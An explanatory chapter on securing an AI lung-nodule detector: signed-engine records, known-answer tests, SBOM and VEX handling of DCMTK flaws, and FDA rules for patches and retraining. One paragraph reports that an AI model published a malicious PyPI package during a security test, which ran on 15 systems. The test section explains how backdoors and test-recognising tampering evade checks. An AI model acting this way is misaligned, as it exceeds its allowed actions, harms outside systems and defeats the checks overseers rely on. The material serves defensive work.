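If the server builds its own engine from the manufacturer's model, the installer has to extend the manufacturer's approval to the new file. The server first verifies the signed source model and the compiler, then builds the engine with no network connection. It then runs the engine on a set of test scans and compares the scores with the manufacturer's. The comparison needs a small tolerance because different calculation methods round numbers differently, so a score of 0.912 might come out as 0.911. If the engine passes, the server writes a record with the digests of the source model and the engine, the GPU type, the compiler version and the test results. The TPM signs this record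 with a key that never leaves the chip, and the server checks the engine against the record at every later start.

This is weaker than a signature from the manufacturer. Someone who controls the server during installation could substitute an engine that passes the tests and get it recorded as genuine. This risk would be lower if the manufacturer also received the record and the engine, checked them again and signed with its own key. The server also has to repeat the procedure when the hospital replaces the GPU or when an update requires a new engine. A small manufacturer might reasonably skip compilation and accept a slower detector.

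### Test scans with known answers

In a known-answer test, the server analyses a fixed scan and compares the result with the one the manufacturer recorded. The test can run every night under an invented patient's name and cover the whole path from the gateway to the PACS. This can reveal faults that a digest check would miss, such as a failing GPU or a gateway that drops results. The PACS must keep the invented patient off the radiologists' worklists.

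A good set of test scans includes findings that score just above and just below the 0.50 threshold, so that even a small change to the threshold adds or removes a mark. If the only nodule in the test scan scored 0.97, the test would still pass after someone raised the threshold to 0.95.

Even a good set misses a lot. A backdoor stays hidden unless a test scan happens to contain the trigger. Small changes can also get through by luck. Suppose altered weights make the detector miss one nodule in 20, at random. The chance that it still finds all of the test nodules is:

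- 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% with 20 test nodules
- 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% with 100 test nodules

Running the same 20 nodules every night doesn't improve these odds, because the same weights give the same answers each time. If the change affects only nodules below 6 millimetres and the set has none that small, the test will never detect it. Adding new scans from time to time helps. An intruder with a copy of the test scans could also program the server to recognise them and return the stored answers, so the manufacturer should keep some scans off the server until it needs them.

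### What should happen when a check fails?

If a digest or signature is wrong, the detector should stop analysing scans. Continuing with a warning would leave the radiologist to guess which marks to believe. The detector also shouldn't switch to an unsigned backup, because an intruder could cause a failure to trigger the switch. It can restore a second copy of release 17 if that copy passes every check.

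Radiologists must still be able to read scans without delay when the detector is stopped, so the scanner should always send images straight to the PACS and only a copy to the detector. The viewer should display "AI analysis unavailable" beside each affected scan. If the software also moves urgent scans up the reading list, the list should go back to its normal order.

The alert should go to the hospital's IT staff and the manufacturer, and a copy of the log should be kept on another machine. The alert should give the time of the last successful check. If that was at 2 a.m. and the failure came at 9 a.m., a radiologist needs to look again at the scans the detector analysed in those seven hours. The staff should save the altered files before reinstalling the release, because those files may be the only evidence of what the intruder changed.

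Some failures don't justify an immediate stop. For example, an offline server might have a month-old revocation list even though every file still matches. The detector could warn the IT staff and keep running for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. If it shut down whenever an engineer's visit was late, the hospital would soon ask for a way to switch the checks off.

Strict checks also let an intruder disable the detector easily, by changing a single byte. For a nodule detector working alongside a radiologist, losing the marks for a day is usually safer than showing false ones. That is less clear for software that alerts doctors to a possible stroke, where a delay of minutes can harm the patient. Its manufacturer might keep a second verified server ready to take over.

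## What belongs in the dependency inventory, and how is it used?

A valid signature doesn't rule out security flaws in the approved software. If `detector.bin` contains a library with a flaw that nobody had discovered when the manufacturer signed the release, every check still passes. The manufacturer has to give the FDA an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of the software's components. This list is most useful later, when someone announces a flaw and the manufacturer has to find out whether its product is affected.

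### What is on the nodule detector's server?

The inventory below covers release 17 of the detector and lists real components in an invented combination. Most of the software runs in a container, a package that includes a program and the system libraries it needs. An inference server is a program that keeps a model loaded and passes scans to it.

| Part | Component in release 17 | What it handles | In Python's package list? |
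|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Ubuntu Server 24.04 | All network traffic | No |
| Container base | Ubuntu 22.04, with OpenSSL 3.0 | Encrypted connections | No |
| DICOM receiver and parser | DCMTK 3.7.0, compiled into `detector.bin` | Connection requests and headers | No |
| Image codecs | GDCM 3.2.2, OpenJPEG and CharLS, inside `python-gdcm` | Compressed pixels | Only `python-gdcm` |
| Python packages | PyTorch, MONAI, `cryptography` and about 60 others | Preprocessing, results, signatures | Yes |
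| Numerical libraries | OpenBLAS, inside NumPy | Arrays of pixel values | Only NumPy |
| Inference server | NVIDIA Triton 26.05 | Prepared scans and scores | No |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA driver 580 | Everything sent to the GPU | No |
| Model files | `lung.safetensors`, `nodule.safetensors` | Prepared scans | No |

The dependency inventory should list the Python packages that the team chose to install, the other packages those need (called transitive dependencies), and the compiled libraries inside all of these packages. Python's package manager can list the packages but not the compiled libraries inside them.

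Most Python packages come as wheels, which are ready-to-install archives. Developers often copy compiled libraries into a wheel so that it works on any Linux machine. NumPy's wheel includes OpenBLAS, a library for fast matrix arithmetic. The `python-gdcm` wheel includes GDCM, a DICOM toolkit with its own copies of OpenJPEG and CharLS for decompressing images. The package manager lists only `python-gdcm`, so a search for OpenJPEG finds nothing, even though OpenJPEG decompresses JPEG 2000 scans.

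Leaving out the codecs would be a serious omission, because they process bytes that an attacker may control. In March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that a crafted file could stop software that uses GDCM (*ICSMA-26-083-01*, 2026). The affected version was 3.2.2, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26-297)* (2026), so the nodule detector would need a fix. Blue Goat Cyber's *Medixant RadiAnt DICOM* describes an image viewer that malicious JPEG-compressed pixels could similarly crash.

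A component can also appear twice. The detector has one copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, in its container base and another inside the `cryptography` package. An engineer who updates the first may not realise that the second is still vulnerable. Root.cz's *OpenSSL opravuje kritickou chybu v DTLS umožňující vyzradit obsah paměti* warns administrators about such bundled copies.

Since 2025, a Python standard has let developers include an SBOM in a wheel to describe its bundled libraries. This will help as more packages adopt the standard, but the manufacturer can't assume that a wheel without an SBOM contains no compiled libraries.

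### Which facts to record about each component

The usual baseline for a software bill of materials (SBOM) came from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which published seven minimum data fields in 2021. FDA guidance drew on them, according to FOSSA, a company that sells SBOM tools. On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced that baseline with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which adds ten fields.

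The FDA also asks for two facts about each component: whether its developers still maintain it, and when support will end. The entry for DCMTK, an open-source DICOM toolkit, might look like this:

| Field | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 2021 | DCMTK |
| Version | 2021 | 3.7.0 |
| Producer (formerly "supplier") | 2021 | OFFIS, a German research institute |
| Identifier | 2021 | A standard code that vulnerability databases also use |
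| Dependency relationship | 2021 | Part of `detector.bin`; uses OpenSSL |
| Hash value and algorithm | 2026 | SHA-256 digest of the source archive |
| Licence | 2026 | BSD |
| Level of support | FDA | Actively maintained |
| End-of-support date | FDA | None announced |

The other two fields from 2021 are the SBOM's author and its date. The remaining new fields also describe the SBOM itself: the author's signature, the SBOM's version, the name and version of its format, the name and version of the tool that made it, and the "generation context", which is whether the tool worked from source code, the build or the finished product. The generation context greatly affects how much the tool could find.

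*CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that, under CISA's revision, an SBOM should also cover all transitive dependencies and distinguish information its author doesn't know from information the author is withholding. This distinction helps a hospital identify which missing information it can request from the author.

The revision creates no new legal requirements, and the FDA's February 2026 guidance predates it. A manufacturer could still meet the FDA's recommendations with the older fields, but the digest alone is a good reason to adopt the new ones, because it can distinguish copies of a library that have the same version number but contain different code.

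OpenSSL shows why the end-of-support date matters. Its developers stopped publishing free security updates for version 3.0 on 7 September 2026, according to SC Media's *High-severity OpenSSL flaw can leak memory or crash programs*. When they later fixed a serious flaw, only customers with premium support got the fix for 3.0. Ubuntu maintains its own copy of OpenSSL 3.0 for longer, so the detector's container base can still get updates. The manufacturer should therefore record the date that applies to the copy it uses.

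### Recording the model and its training data

CISA's 2026 document names two formats for SBOMs. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and began mainly as a way to record software licences, while CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Both can list ordinary components, and either would satisfy the minimum elements. They describe models differently:

| What to record | CycloneDX, from version 1.5 | SPDX, from version 3.0 |
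|---|---|---|
| Model file | A component of type `machine-learning-model` | An `AIPackage` |
| Facts about the model | A model card with its design, inputs, outputs, test results and limitations | Fields for the type of model, its training, its accuracy and its limitations |
| Training scans | A component of type `data` | A `DatasetPackage`, with fields for size, known bias and anonymisation |
| Link between them | A reference in the model card | A relationship called `trainedOn` |

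SPDX describes the training data slightly better because it gives the dataset its own detailed entry. But many tools still produce SPDX 2, which has no special fields for AI. CycloneDX is probably the easier choice for the nodule detector, since it can also record whether a flaw affects the product.

In the SBOM, the manufacturer can record the digest of its signed list of training scans, but it shouldn't list every scan. The digest identifies exactly which data went into release 17 without revealing who is in the collection.

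US law probably doesn't require the SBOM to include the weights. Section 524B doesn't define "software component". The manufacturer trained `nodule.safetensors` itself, and the file contains numbers rather than a program. A pretrained network downloaded from the internet looks more like an open-source component, but the manufacturer could still argue that the weights are data rather than software.

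Good practice more clearly favors listing both model files in the inventory. CISA applies its minimum elements to AI software and counts AI systems among the possible components. The manufacturer already calculates a digest for each model file, so adding them takes little work. Listing the pretrained network that the detector started from would be even more valuable, because if someone later found a backdoor in that network, the manufacturer could quickly identify the releases based on it.

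The most detailed advice comes from the G7's cybersecurity working group, which published minimum elements for AI software bills of materials (SBOMs) on 12 May 2026, following up on the broad principles it had set out in June 2025 (G7, 2026). In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, credits its Italian and German counterparts with negotiating the text.

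Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven "clusters" of information, one each for the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. They include model lineage (the earlier models that a model came from) and the source and sensitivity of the training data. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that these elements supplement an ordinary SBOM rather than replace it.

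CISA calls the G7 elements neither exhaustive nor mandatory, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CISA, G7 release guidance for AI software ‘ingredients list’* (2026). CISA also chose not to add AI-specific fields to its July revision and referred readers to the G7 text, as Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports. A manufacturer can therefore leave out the G7 elements without breaking a rule, but an FDA reviewer may still ask where a model came from.

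### Building the list and testing it

The manufacturer should generate the SBOM from the product it ships, because a list made from the source code may include testing tools that never reach the hospital and miss everything in the container base. But a scan of the finished container also has gaps. DCMTK is compiled into `detector.bin`, so there is no separate DCMTK file for a scanner to recognise. The build record lists DCMTK, so the manufacturer needs to combine that record with the scan.

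In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Sheng Yu, Wei Song and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools produced inconsistent lists of dependencies, and all four missed some. They relied on the files in which developers declare what a project needs, and each tool read those files differently.

The differences also affect vulnerability scans. In *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection* (2024), Eric O'Donoghue and colleagues made SBOMs for 2,313 container images and checked them for known vulnerabilities. The results varied widely depending on which tool generated the SBOM. Neither study shows how well the tools would do on a medical device, but both give good reason not to trust a single scan.

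The manufacturer can test its list for completeness:

1. List every program and compiled library in the finished container, and match each one to an SBOM entry. Suppose there are 412 files and 397 have a match. An engineer then has to identify the other 15.
2. Run the detector on test scans that use every supported type of compression, and record which libraries the operating system loads. Any library without an entry is a gap.
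3. Compile a harmless library with a known version into a test build, and check whether it appears in the SBOM.

The first two tests find separate files, and the third checks for libraries hidden inside a larger program. None of them verifies the version numbers, which an engineer can check by comparing a sample of entries with the source archives used in the build.

If the hospital supplies the operating system and GPU driver, the manufacturer can't know which versions will be installed next year, so it should list the versions it tested and have the detector report the ones installed.

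### The DCMTK advisory

On 30 June 2026 CISA published advisory ICSMA-26-181-01, which covers five flaws in DCMTK. Abhinav Agarwal, an independent researcher, had found them using ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT and then confirmed them by hand, according to HIPAA Journal. Agarwal (2026), in *OFFIS DCMTK*, explains what each flaw requires:

| Flaw | Score | Where it is | What an attacker could do |
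|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-50003 | 9.8 | Clients that fetch files with C-GET in "bit-preserving" mode | Write files outside the chosen folder |
| CVE-2026-52868 | 8.2 | `wlmscpfs`, a server for appointment lists | Read some patients' records from another list |
| CVE-2026-50254 | 7.5 | Code that handles connection requests | Use up memory until the service stops |
| CVE-2026-35505 | 7.5 | Code that handles connection requests and replies | The same |
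| CVE-2026-44628 | 7.5 | `wlmscpfs` | Crash the server |

The manufacturer first has to check whether its version of DCMTK is affected. HIPAA Journal reports that the flaws affect versions before 3.7.0, which would exclude the nodule detector. But the official record for the most serious flaw, CVE Program's *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit Path Traversal* (2026), lists 3.7.0 as affected, as does Agarwal's post, so the detector contains an affected version.

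The next step is to check whether hostile input can reach the flawed code. The 9.8 flaw matters only if a program fetches files with C-GET, a DICOM command for downloading images, and uses a particular storage mode. The gateway sends scans to the nodule detector, which never fetches them. The C-GET code may be inside `detector.bin`, but nothing calls it. The detector also doesn't include `wlmscpfs`, so two more flaws don't apply.

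The two memory flaws are different because the detector has to accept connections to receive scans, and an attacker can send a malformed connection request without a password. Someone on the hospital network could send these requests repeatedly until the detector ran out of memory and stopped. The harm would be missing results, since the attacker couldn't use these flaws to change a score or copy a scan. The second flaw also has a client version, which a rogue PACS could exploit when the detector connects to send its results.

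The manufacturer can report these conclusions in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which tells customers' software whether a known flaw affects a product. It has four possible statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. "Not affected" needs a reason, and "affected" needs advice on what to do. The statement for release 17 might read:

| Flaw | Status | Reason or action |
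|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-50003 | Not affected | Vulnerable code not in execute path: the product never uses C-GET |
| CVE-2026-52868 | Not affected | Vulnerable code not present: the product doesn't include `wlmscpfs` |
| CVE-2026-44628 | Not affected | Vulnerable code not present: same reason |
| CVE-2026-50254 | Affected | Accept DICOM connections only from the gateway until the update arrives |
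| CVE-2026-35505 | Affected | Same, and connect only to the hospital's own PACS |

The installation manual tells the hospital to block other connections, but that isn't enough to justify marking the last two "not affected". The manufacturer doesn't control the firewall, and an intruder who took over the gateway could still send the requests.

Agarwal reported the flaws on 11 May, and the developers had finished their fixes by 29 May. But on 30 June the fixes were still only in the current development code, not in a numbered release. An undated DCMTK roadmap shows the next release, 3.7.1, as still open, with 20 of its 22 issues closed. At that point, the manufacturer could either use the development code, which included many other changes, or copy the two relevant fixes into 3.7.0. Copying them is less likely to break other parts of the detector.

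The patched library would still be version 3.7.0, so a scanner that compares only version numbers would keep reporting the flaws. Linux distributors cause the same problem when they patch older versions. Debian fixed an earlier DCMTK flaw in its copy of version 3.6.5, according to its *CVE-2025-14607*, although the DCMTK developers released their fix in 3.7.0. openSUSE moved to 3.7.0 instead, according to its *Security update for dcmtk*. CycloneDX can record patches, and a VEX status of "fixed" can stop the false alarm.

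The manufacturer has to repeat the check for each new advisory. An October 2026 notice from the Japanese vulnerability database JVN (2026) lists a CISA advisory on dcm4che, another DICOM toolkit. A search of the inventory would show within seconds that the nodule detector doesn't contain dcm4che, so the manufacturer wouldn't need to examine its code. But in December, CISA published a second advisory on DCMTK (JVN, 2026), and the manufacturer would have to examine its code again.

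### What Philips told its customers

Philips published a notice on the five DCMTK flaws on 8 July, eight days after CISA's advisory. The company said it knew of no affected Philips products "at this time" and was still analysing the flaws. The notice doesn't list which products contain DCMTK or explain why the flaws don't affect them. Customers with service contracts could look for product-specific information on a private portal.

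A hospital would find it hard to act on the public notice, because "no products are known to be impacted" could mean that Philips had checked every product or that it had only started checking. A VEX statement for each product would remove the doubt, because VEX has separate statuses for "not affected" and "under investigation."

Philips (2026) published a more detailed notice two weeks earlier about a Windows flaw. It names six products and tells customers to treat any others as unaffected. All six run on the customer's own operating system, and Philips makes customers responsible for applying the mitigations. The manufacturer of the nodule detector might well take the same position about a hospital's server, which is another reason to list the operating system versions it has tested.

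### Triton and a malicious Python package

An inventory helps only after someone has discovered a problem. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed several flaws in NVIDIA's Triton inference server that together let an outsider take control of it without a password. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and an ordinary Triton feature then let the outsider read and change that memory. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

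Suppose an earlier release of the nodule detector contained Triton 25.06. The SBOM couldn't have revealed the flaws before they were disclosed. Afterwards, the manufacturer could have found the affected hospitals within minutes by searching its SBOMs, provided it had kept those for old releases still in use. It would then have had to check who could connect to Triton, because the flaws are much harder to exploit if Triton accepts requests only from the detector's own program on the same server. That depends on how the manufacturer configured Triton, which an SBOM doesn't normally record.

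A malicious package is harder to find this way because it may have no CVE identifier. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Mythos 5 had published a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python package index, during a misconfigured security test. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

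If an engineer had installed that package by mistake while building the detector, a complete SBOM would have listed it, but a search for known vulnerabilities would probably not have flagged it. Comparing the new SBOM with the previous one works better. Release 17 has about 60 Python packages, so an unfamiliar name should stand out, and an engineer can ask why it is there. Once PyPI or Anthropic had identified the package, the manufacturer could also have searched its SBOMs for the name and digest.

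Even this could come too late, because a Python package can run code while it is being installed. That code might steal a password from the engineer's computer and leave nothing in the finished product, so the SBOM would look normal. To prevent this, the manufacturer needs a fixed list of approved packages with their digests, and a build machine that installs only packages that match it.

### Do SBOMs help attackers and cause false alarms?

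Some manufacturers worry, with some reason, that an SBOM gives attackers a list of weaknesses to try. An intruder who knows that the detector contains DCMTK 3.7.0 can skip flaws in other versions. But programs built with DCMTK normally send the toolkit's name and version when they open a DICOM connection, so anyone who can connect to the detector can learn them without the SBOM. Attackers can also try an exploit without knowing the version. Hospitals, however, need to know which components they have before they can patch them.

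The argument is stronger for components that outsiders can't see, such as the copy of OpenJPEG inside `python-gdcm`. This is a reason to limit who gets the SBOM. Section 524B requires the manufacturer to give it to the FDA but doesn't require publishing it, and the manufacturer can share it with hospitals under a confidentiality agreement.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Besides the five flaws in CISA's June advisory, at least three others reported in 2026 affect DCMTK 3.7.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-5663* describes one in `storescp`, and Debian's *CVE-2026-10194* describes one in `dcmqrscp`. The nodule detector contains neither program. The third is in code that reads XML files, and the detector doesn't read XML. A hospital that matched the SBOM against a vulnerability database would get eight alerts, only two of which would matter.

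Severity scores don't solve this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12805* (2026) rates the XML flaw 2.1, 6.3 or 7.5 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. Of the eight flaws, the C-GET flaw scores highest, but it doesn't affect the nodule detector. One of the toolkit's developers commented in a forum discussion, *Cybersecurity issues reported for DCMTK*, that most reports from security researchers concern somewhat unusual cases. The number of reports may also grow, now that a researcher can find five flaws with the help of ordinary AI subscriptions.

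VEX statements are the best reply to this objection, because the manufacturer examines each flaw once and every hospital can use the answer. Without them, each hospital has to investigate all eight alerts or ignore them. But hospitals have to trust the manufacturer's result, and "not affected" is also the answer that costs the manufacturer least. The claim is easier to challenge when the manufacturer gives a specific reason. For example, a hospital that sees the detector fetching scans with C-GET would know that the statement for release 17 was wrong.

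A correct VEX statement can also become wrong after an update. If release 18 let radiologists call up old scans for comparison, it might fetch them with C-GET, and the 9.8 flaw could then affect it. The manufacturer should therefore tie each statement to one release and repeat the analysis for the next.

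## Can a manufacturer ship a security patch without new authorisation?

In the United States, a manufacturer can usually ship a security patch without new authorisation. If the patch only strengthens security and doesn't affect the device's safety, performance or intended use, the manufacturer can test it, document it and send it to hospitals without a new 510(k). The nodule detector's manufacturer could therefore fix the two DCMTK flaws that affect release 17 without waiting for the FDA. A patch that also shifts the detector's scores may need a new submission, and a retrained model usually will.

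The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers whether a change needs a new submission. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers how quickly to fix a flaw and whether to report it. Both guidance documents are recommendations.

Both documents were still in force in mid-2026. The FDA listed the software-change guidance as final in June and the postmarket guidance as final in July. According to the FDA, the February 2026 premarket guidance replaced only its own June 2025 version. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the February guidance as a supplement to the postmarket guidance. The postmarket guidance dates from 2016 and cites parts of the old quality-system regulation, so the FDA has added a note telling manufacturers to check the current regulation.

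### Which changes need a new 510(k)?

Under US regulations, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The effect can be good or bad, so a large improvement in accuracy also counts. The FDA turns this rule into a series of questions, which the manufacturer answers in order until one of them settles the matter:

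| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Is the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other impact on the software or device? | Document it; probably no new 510(k) |
| Does it only return the device to the specifications that the FDA last cleared? | Document it; probably no new 510(k) |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? | Probably a new 510(k) |
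| Does it add or alter a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm? | Probably a new 510(k) |
| Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance? | Probably a new 510(k) |

For most security patches, the manufacturer needs to answer only the first question. The FDA's examples include removing a vulnerability that the manufacturer found in its own checks, and adding encryption and a passcode for remote users. In both, the manufacturer's analysis showed no other effect on the device. If testing reveals an unexpected effect, the manufacturer has to answer the questions again. A "yes" to one of the last three questions still applies even if the test results are good.

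The manufacturer decides whether a patch needs a new submission and keeps its reasoning on file, which an FDA inspector can ask to see. The February 2026 guidance describes which security documents to send with a new submission. Emergo, a consultancy, notes that the FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance doesn't change when one is required (Emergo by UL).

The guidance is less clear about urgent patches, because the FDA also says a change intended to significantly affect safety, for example by reducing a known risk, probably needs a new 510(k). A patch for a flaw that could harm patients arguably fits that description. A patch that only closes the flaw would probably still pass the first question, but the manufacturer should explain its reasoning with particular care.

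### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The FDA asks manufacturers to judge each vulnerability by how easily someone could exploit it and how badly that could harm a patient. The risk is controlled if the remaining chance of harm is acceptable, and uncontrolled otherwise. Manufacturers may use a severity score to estimate exploitability. They have to choose one of the two categories even in a borderline case.

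The same weakness can be a controlled or an uncontrolled risk. In one FDA example, a device has an unused open communication port, but the risk is controlled because the device's design prevents anyone from installing unauthorised software remotely. In another example, the risk is uncontrolled because the device has no such protection, so an attacker could use the port to install software that interferes with its operation.

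For the nodule detector, the manufacturer might reach these conclusions:

| Flaw | Worst likely result | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed connection requests use up the server's memory | Marks are missing, but the radiologist can still read the scan | Controlled |
| A log file exposes patients' names and diagnoses | Loss of privacy | Controlled |
| A malformed scan lets an attacker run code and edit scores | A radiologist misses a cancer | Uncontrolled |

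The second row reflects the FDA's definition of patient harm here, which covers only physical injury or damage to health. A flaw that exposed every scan on the server could therefore still be a controlled risk, although privacy law may require much faster action. The first row would be different for software that alerts doctors to strokes.

Section 524B's two patch schedules follow the same distinction. The manufacturer can release a fix for a controlled risk ahead of its regular cycle. The FDA still treats the early patch as routine, even if it goes to many hospitals.

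### Thirty days to warn, sixty days to fix

Under a federal regulation called Part 806, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when it corrects a device to reduce a risk to health. The report is due within ten working days of starting the correction. Routine patches for controlled risks generally don't need one. For an uncontrolled risk, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirement if the manufacturer meets all four of these conditions:

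1. It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells its customers, identifies temporary protections and makes a plan to fix the problem.
3. Within 60 days of learning of it, it fixes the flaw, validates the change and distributes the fix, bringing the risk down to an acceptable level.
4. It actively participates in an information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO), a body through which companies warn each other about threats, and gives that body its customer notices.

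The notice to customers must describe the flaw and its likely effect, list any temporary protections, and say that the manufacturer is working on the problem and will announce a fix. To meet the fourth condition, the manufacturer must be a member of an ISAO, share information about vulnerabilities, and have a documented process for acting on the warnings it receives.

If the nodule detector's manufacturer learned of a flaw on 1 March, it would have to warn hospitals by 31 March and distribute a fix by 30 April. These deadlines still apply while a supplier prepares its own fix, so a manufacturer that waited for DCMTK's next numbered release could easily miss the 30 April deadline.

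A temporary protection can meet the third condition if it makes the risk acceptable in the long term. In one FDA example, a manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect a device from the network, then sends a patch within 60 days because disconnection isn't a lasting solution. Disconnecting the nodule detector would stop it from receiving scans, which would in effect switch it off.

The first condition is weak for imaging AI. A manufacturer may know of no harm only because nobody has checked whether tampering caused a missed nodule. Before relying on it, the manufacturer should at least compare the server's logs with the results in the PACS at the hospitals most exposed to the flaw.

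A manufacturer that misses a deadline can still ship the patch but must report the correction. If the flaw may have contributed to a death or serious injury, a separate reporting rule applies even if the manufacturer meets the four conditions.

### When a security flaw leads to a recall

In the United States, a recall can mean returning a device or correcting it where it is, for example by installing a patch or restricting access.

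*FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a vulnerability in Intelerad's PACS that allowed attackers to take over an administrator's session, change or delete studies, and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches. The recall was Class 2, the middle of three levels, which the FDA uses when harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or when serious harm is unlikely.

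Yesil's short blog post is a secondary account. It gives no recall number, affected versions or recall start date, so readers cannot tell whether Intelerad met the 30-day and 60-day deadlines. The post does show why the flaw would be more than a routine matter, since someone who can change a study can mislead both the radiologist and any AI that reads it.

An FDA recall entry for GE Healthcare's Centricity imaging products describes a similar problem. Someone could discover the login details that service engineers used, log in to the system and potentially alter patient data. The FDA listed the cause as "software design", and GE sent customers an urgent notice of a device correction.

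### A fix for the DICOM parser

The three cases below start from release 17 of the nodule detector. In each one, the new version would be release 18.

In the simplest case, the manufacturer copies the two DCMTK fixes into the detector. The only purpose of this change is to stop malformed connection requests from using up the server's memory. To rely on the first FDA question, the manufacturer has to show that the change affects nothing else.

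A manufacturer does not need to examine the model to test whether a security patch changes its input. An engineer runs several thousand ordinary scans through the old and new versions of the software, covering every supported scanner and type of compression. For each scan, the test program calculates a digest of the numbers that reach the first network. If the digests match, the patch has not changed the model's input for those scans. The engineer also sends malformed requests to confirm that the fix works.

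Stricter input checks can reject usable scans. Suppose the new version rejects 14 of 5,000 scans because an old scanner writes one header field incorrectly. The patch would stop the detector from working for some patients, so the manufacturer couldn't claim that it had no impact beyond security. The manufacturer could change the patch to accept scans with that harmless error and repeat the test, or continue with the FDA's remaining questions.

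Even a DICOM fix unrelated to security may not need a submission. In an FDA example, a programming error stops a PACS from automatically fetching a patient's earlier scans. The correction only brings the product in line with its cleared specification, so the manufacturer documents it and ships it.

### A library upgrade that shifts the scores

If a flaw in PyTorch forces the manufacturer to upgrade, the new version may round numbers slightly differently, which would shift the model's scores even though its weights haven't changed. The FDA calls a new library or driver an "infrastructure" change and asks manufacturers to assess its effects carefully. Unexpected effects are less likely if the software consists of clearly separated modules.

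The manufacturer needs a regression test, which checks whether a change has damaged something that used to work. It sets aside 1,200 scans containing 500 nodules confirmed by radiologists, and never uses them for training or for choosing the threshold. The test has five steps:

1. Write down the acceptable limits before seeing any results.
2. Run release 17 twice to measure how much its scores vary by themselves.
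3. Run releases 17 and 18 on every supported type of GPU.
4. Match the findings by position and compare their scores and marks.
5. Ask a radiologist to review every mark that appeared or disappeared.

These five invented findings show why the average shift isn't enough. The detector marks anything that scores at least 0.50:

| Finding | Release 17 | Release 18 | Shift | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
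| A | 0.914 | 0.915 | +0.001 | None |
| B | 0.731 | 0.733 | +0.002 | None |
| C | 0.503 | 0.498 | −0.005 | Lost |
| D | 0.497 | 0.501 | +0.004 | Gained |
| E | 0.212 | 0.210 | −0.002 | None |

The average shift is exactly zero, but the mark on C has disappeared and a new one has appeared on D. If C is a cancer and D is a blood vessel, the new version is worse for both patients.

The number of changed marks depends on how many findings score close to the threshold. If the full test set has about three findings per 0.001 of score around 0.50, and scores move up or down by 0.003 on average, the manufacturer should expect about 3 × 3 = 9 changed marks.

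Say that six marks disappear, four of them on real nodules, and three appear, one of them on a real nodule. Release 17 marked 450 of the 500 nodules, and release 18 marks 447, a loss of 0.6 percentage points. A rough 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(4 + 1) / 500 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The true loss could therefore be as high as about 1.5 points. This is only an approximation, because so few nodules changed.

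| Check | Limit set beforehand | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in score | 0.001 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| Largest plausible loss of real nodules | 2 points | About 1.5 points | Yes |
| Extra false marks | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Loss on any one type of scanner | 3 points | 5 points (3 of 60 nodules) | No |

The new version exceeded the limit that the manufacturer set in advance. Although the three nodules could be a coincidence, the manufacturer can't treat this as a pure security patch until it finds the cause. It could copy the security fix into the old version of PyTorch, as it did with DCMTK, and leave the arithmetic unchanged.

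Lowering the threshold to 0.495 might restore the lost marks, but it would also add false ones. This would change the detector's performance for no security purpose, so it would need its own assessment.

The manufacturer also has to compare release 18 with the version that the FDA last cleared, because small changes add up. Suppose that was release 12, which marked 455 of the 500 nodules. Release 18 misses 12 of those 455 and marks 4 that release 12 missed. The net loss is 1.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the true loss could be over 3 points. Release 18 fails this comparison, even though every release may have passed against the one before it.

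The FDA doesn't say how many missed nodules would be "significant", so the manufacturer has to choose and justify its own limits. A limit of 2 points might be reasonable for a detector that works alongside a radiologist, but software that clears scans without a radiologist would need a stricter one.

### Retraining after someone finds poisoned data

In the third case, the manufacturer discovers that one hospital supplied poisoned scans, removes them and retrains the networks. Although the purpose is security, retraining produces new weights that could perform differently on any patient, so the change can't pass the first question.

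The closest FDA example is a change to an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) because the change affects how many of these rhythms the device detects. The FDA also warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same. Retraining the nodule detector keeps the program code but replaces what the model has learned, which is at least as important as the code.

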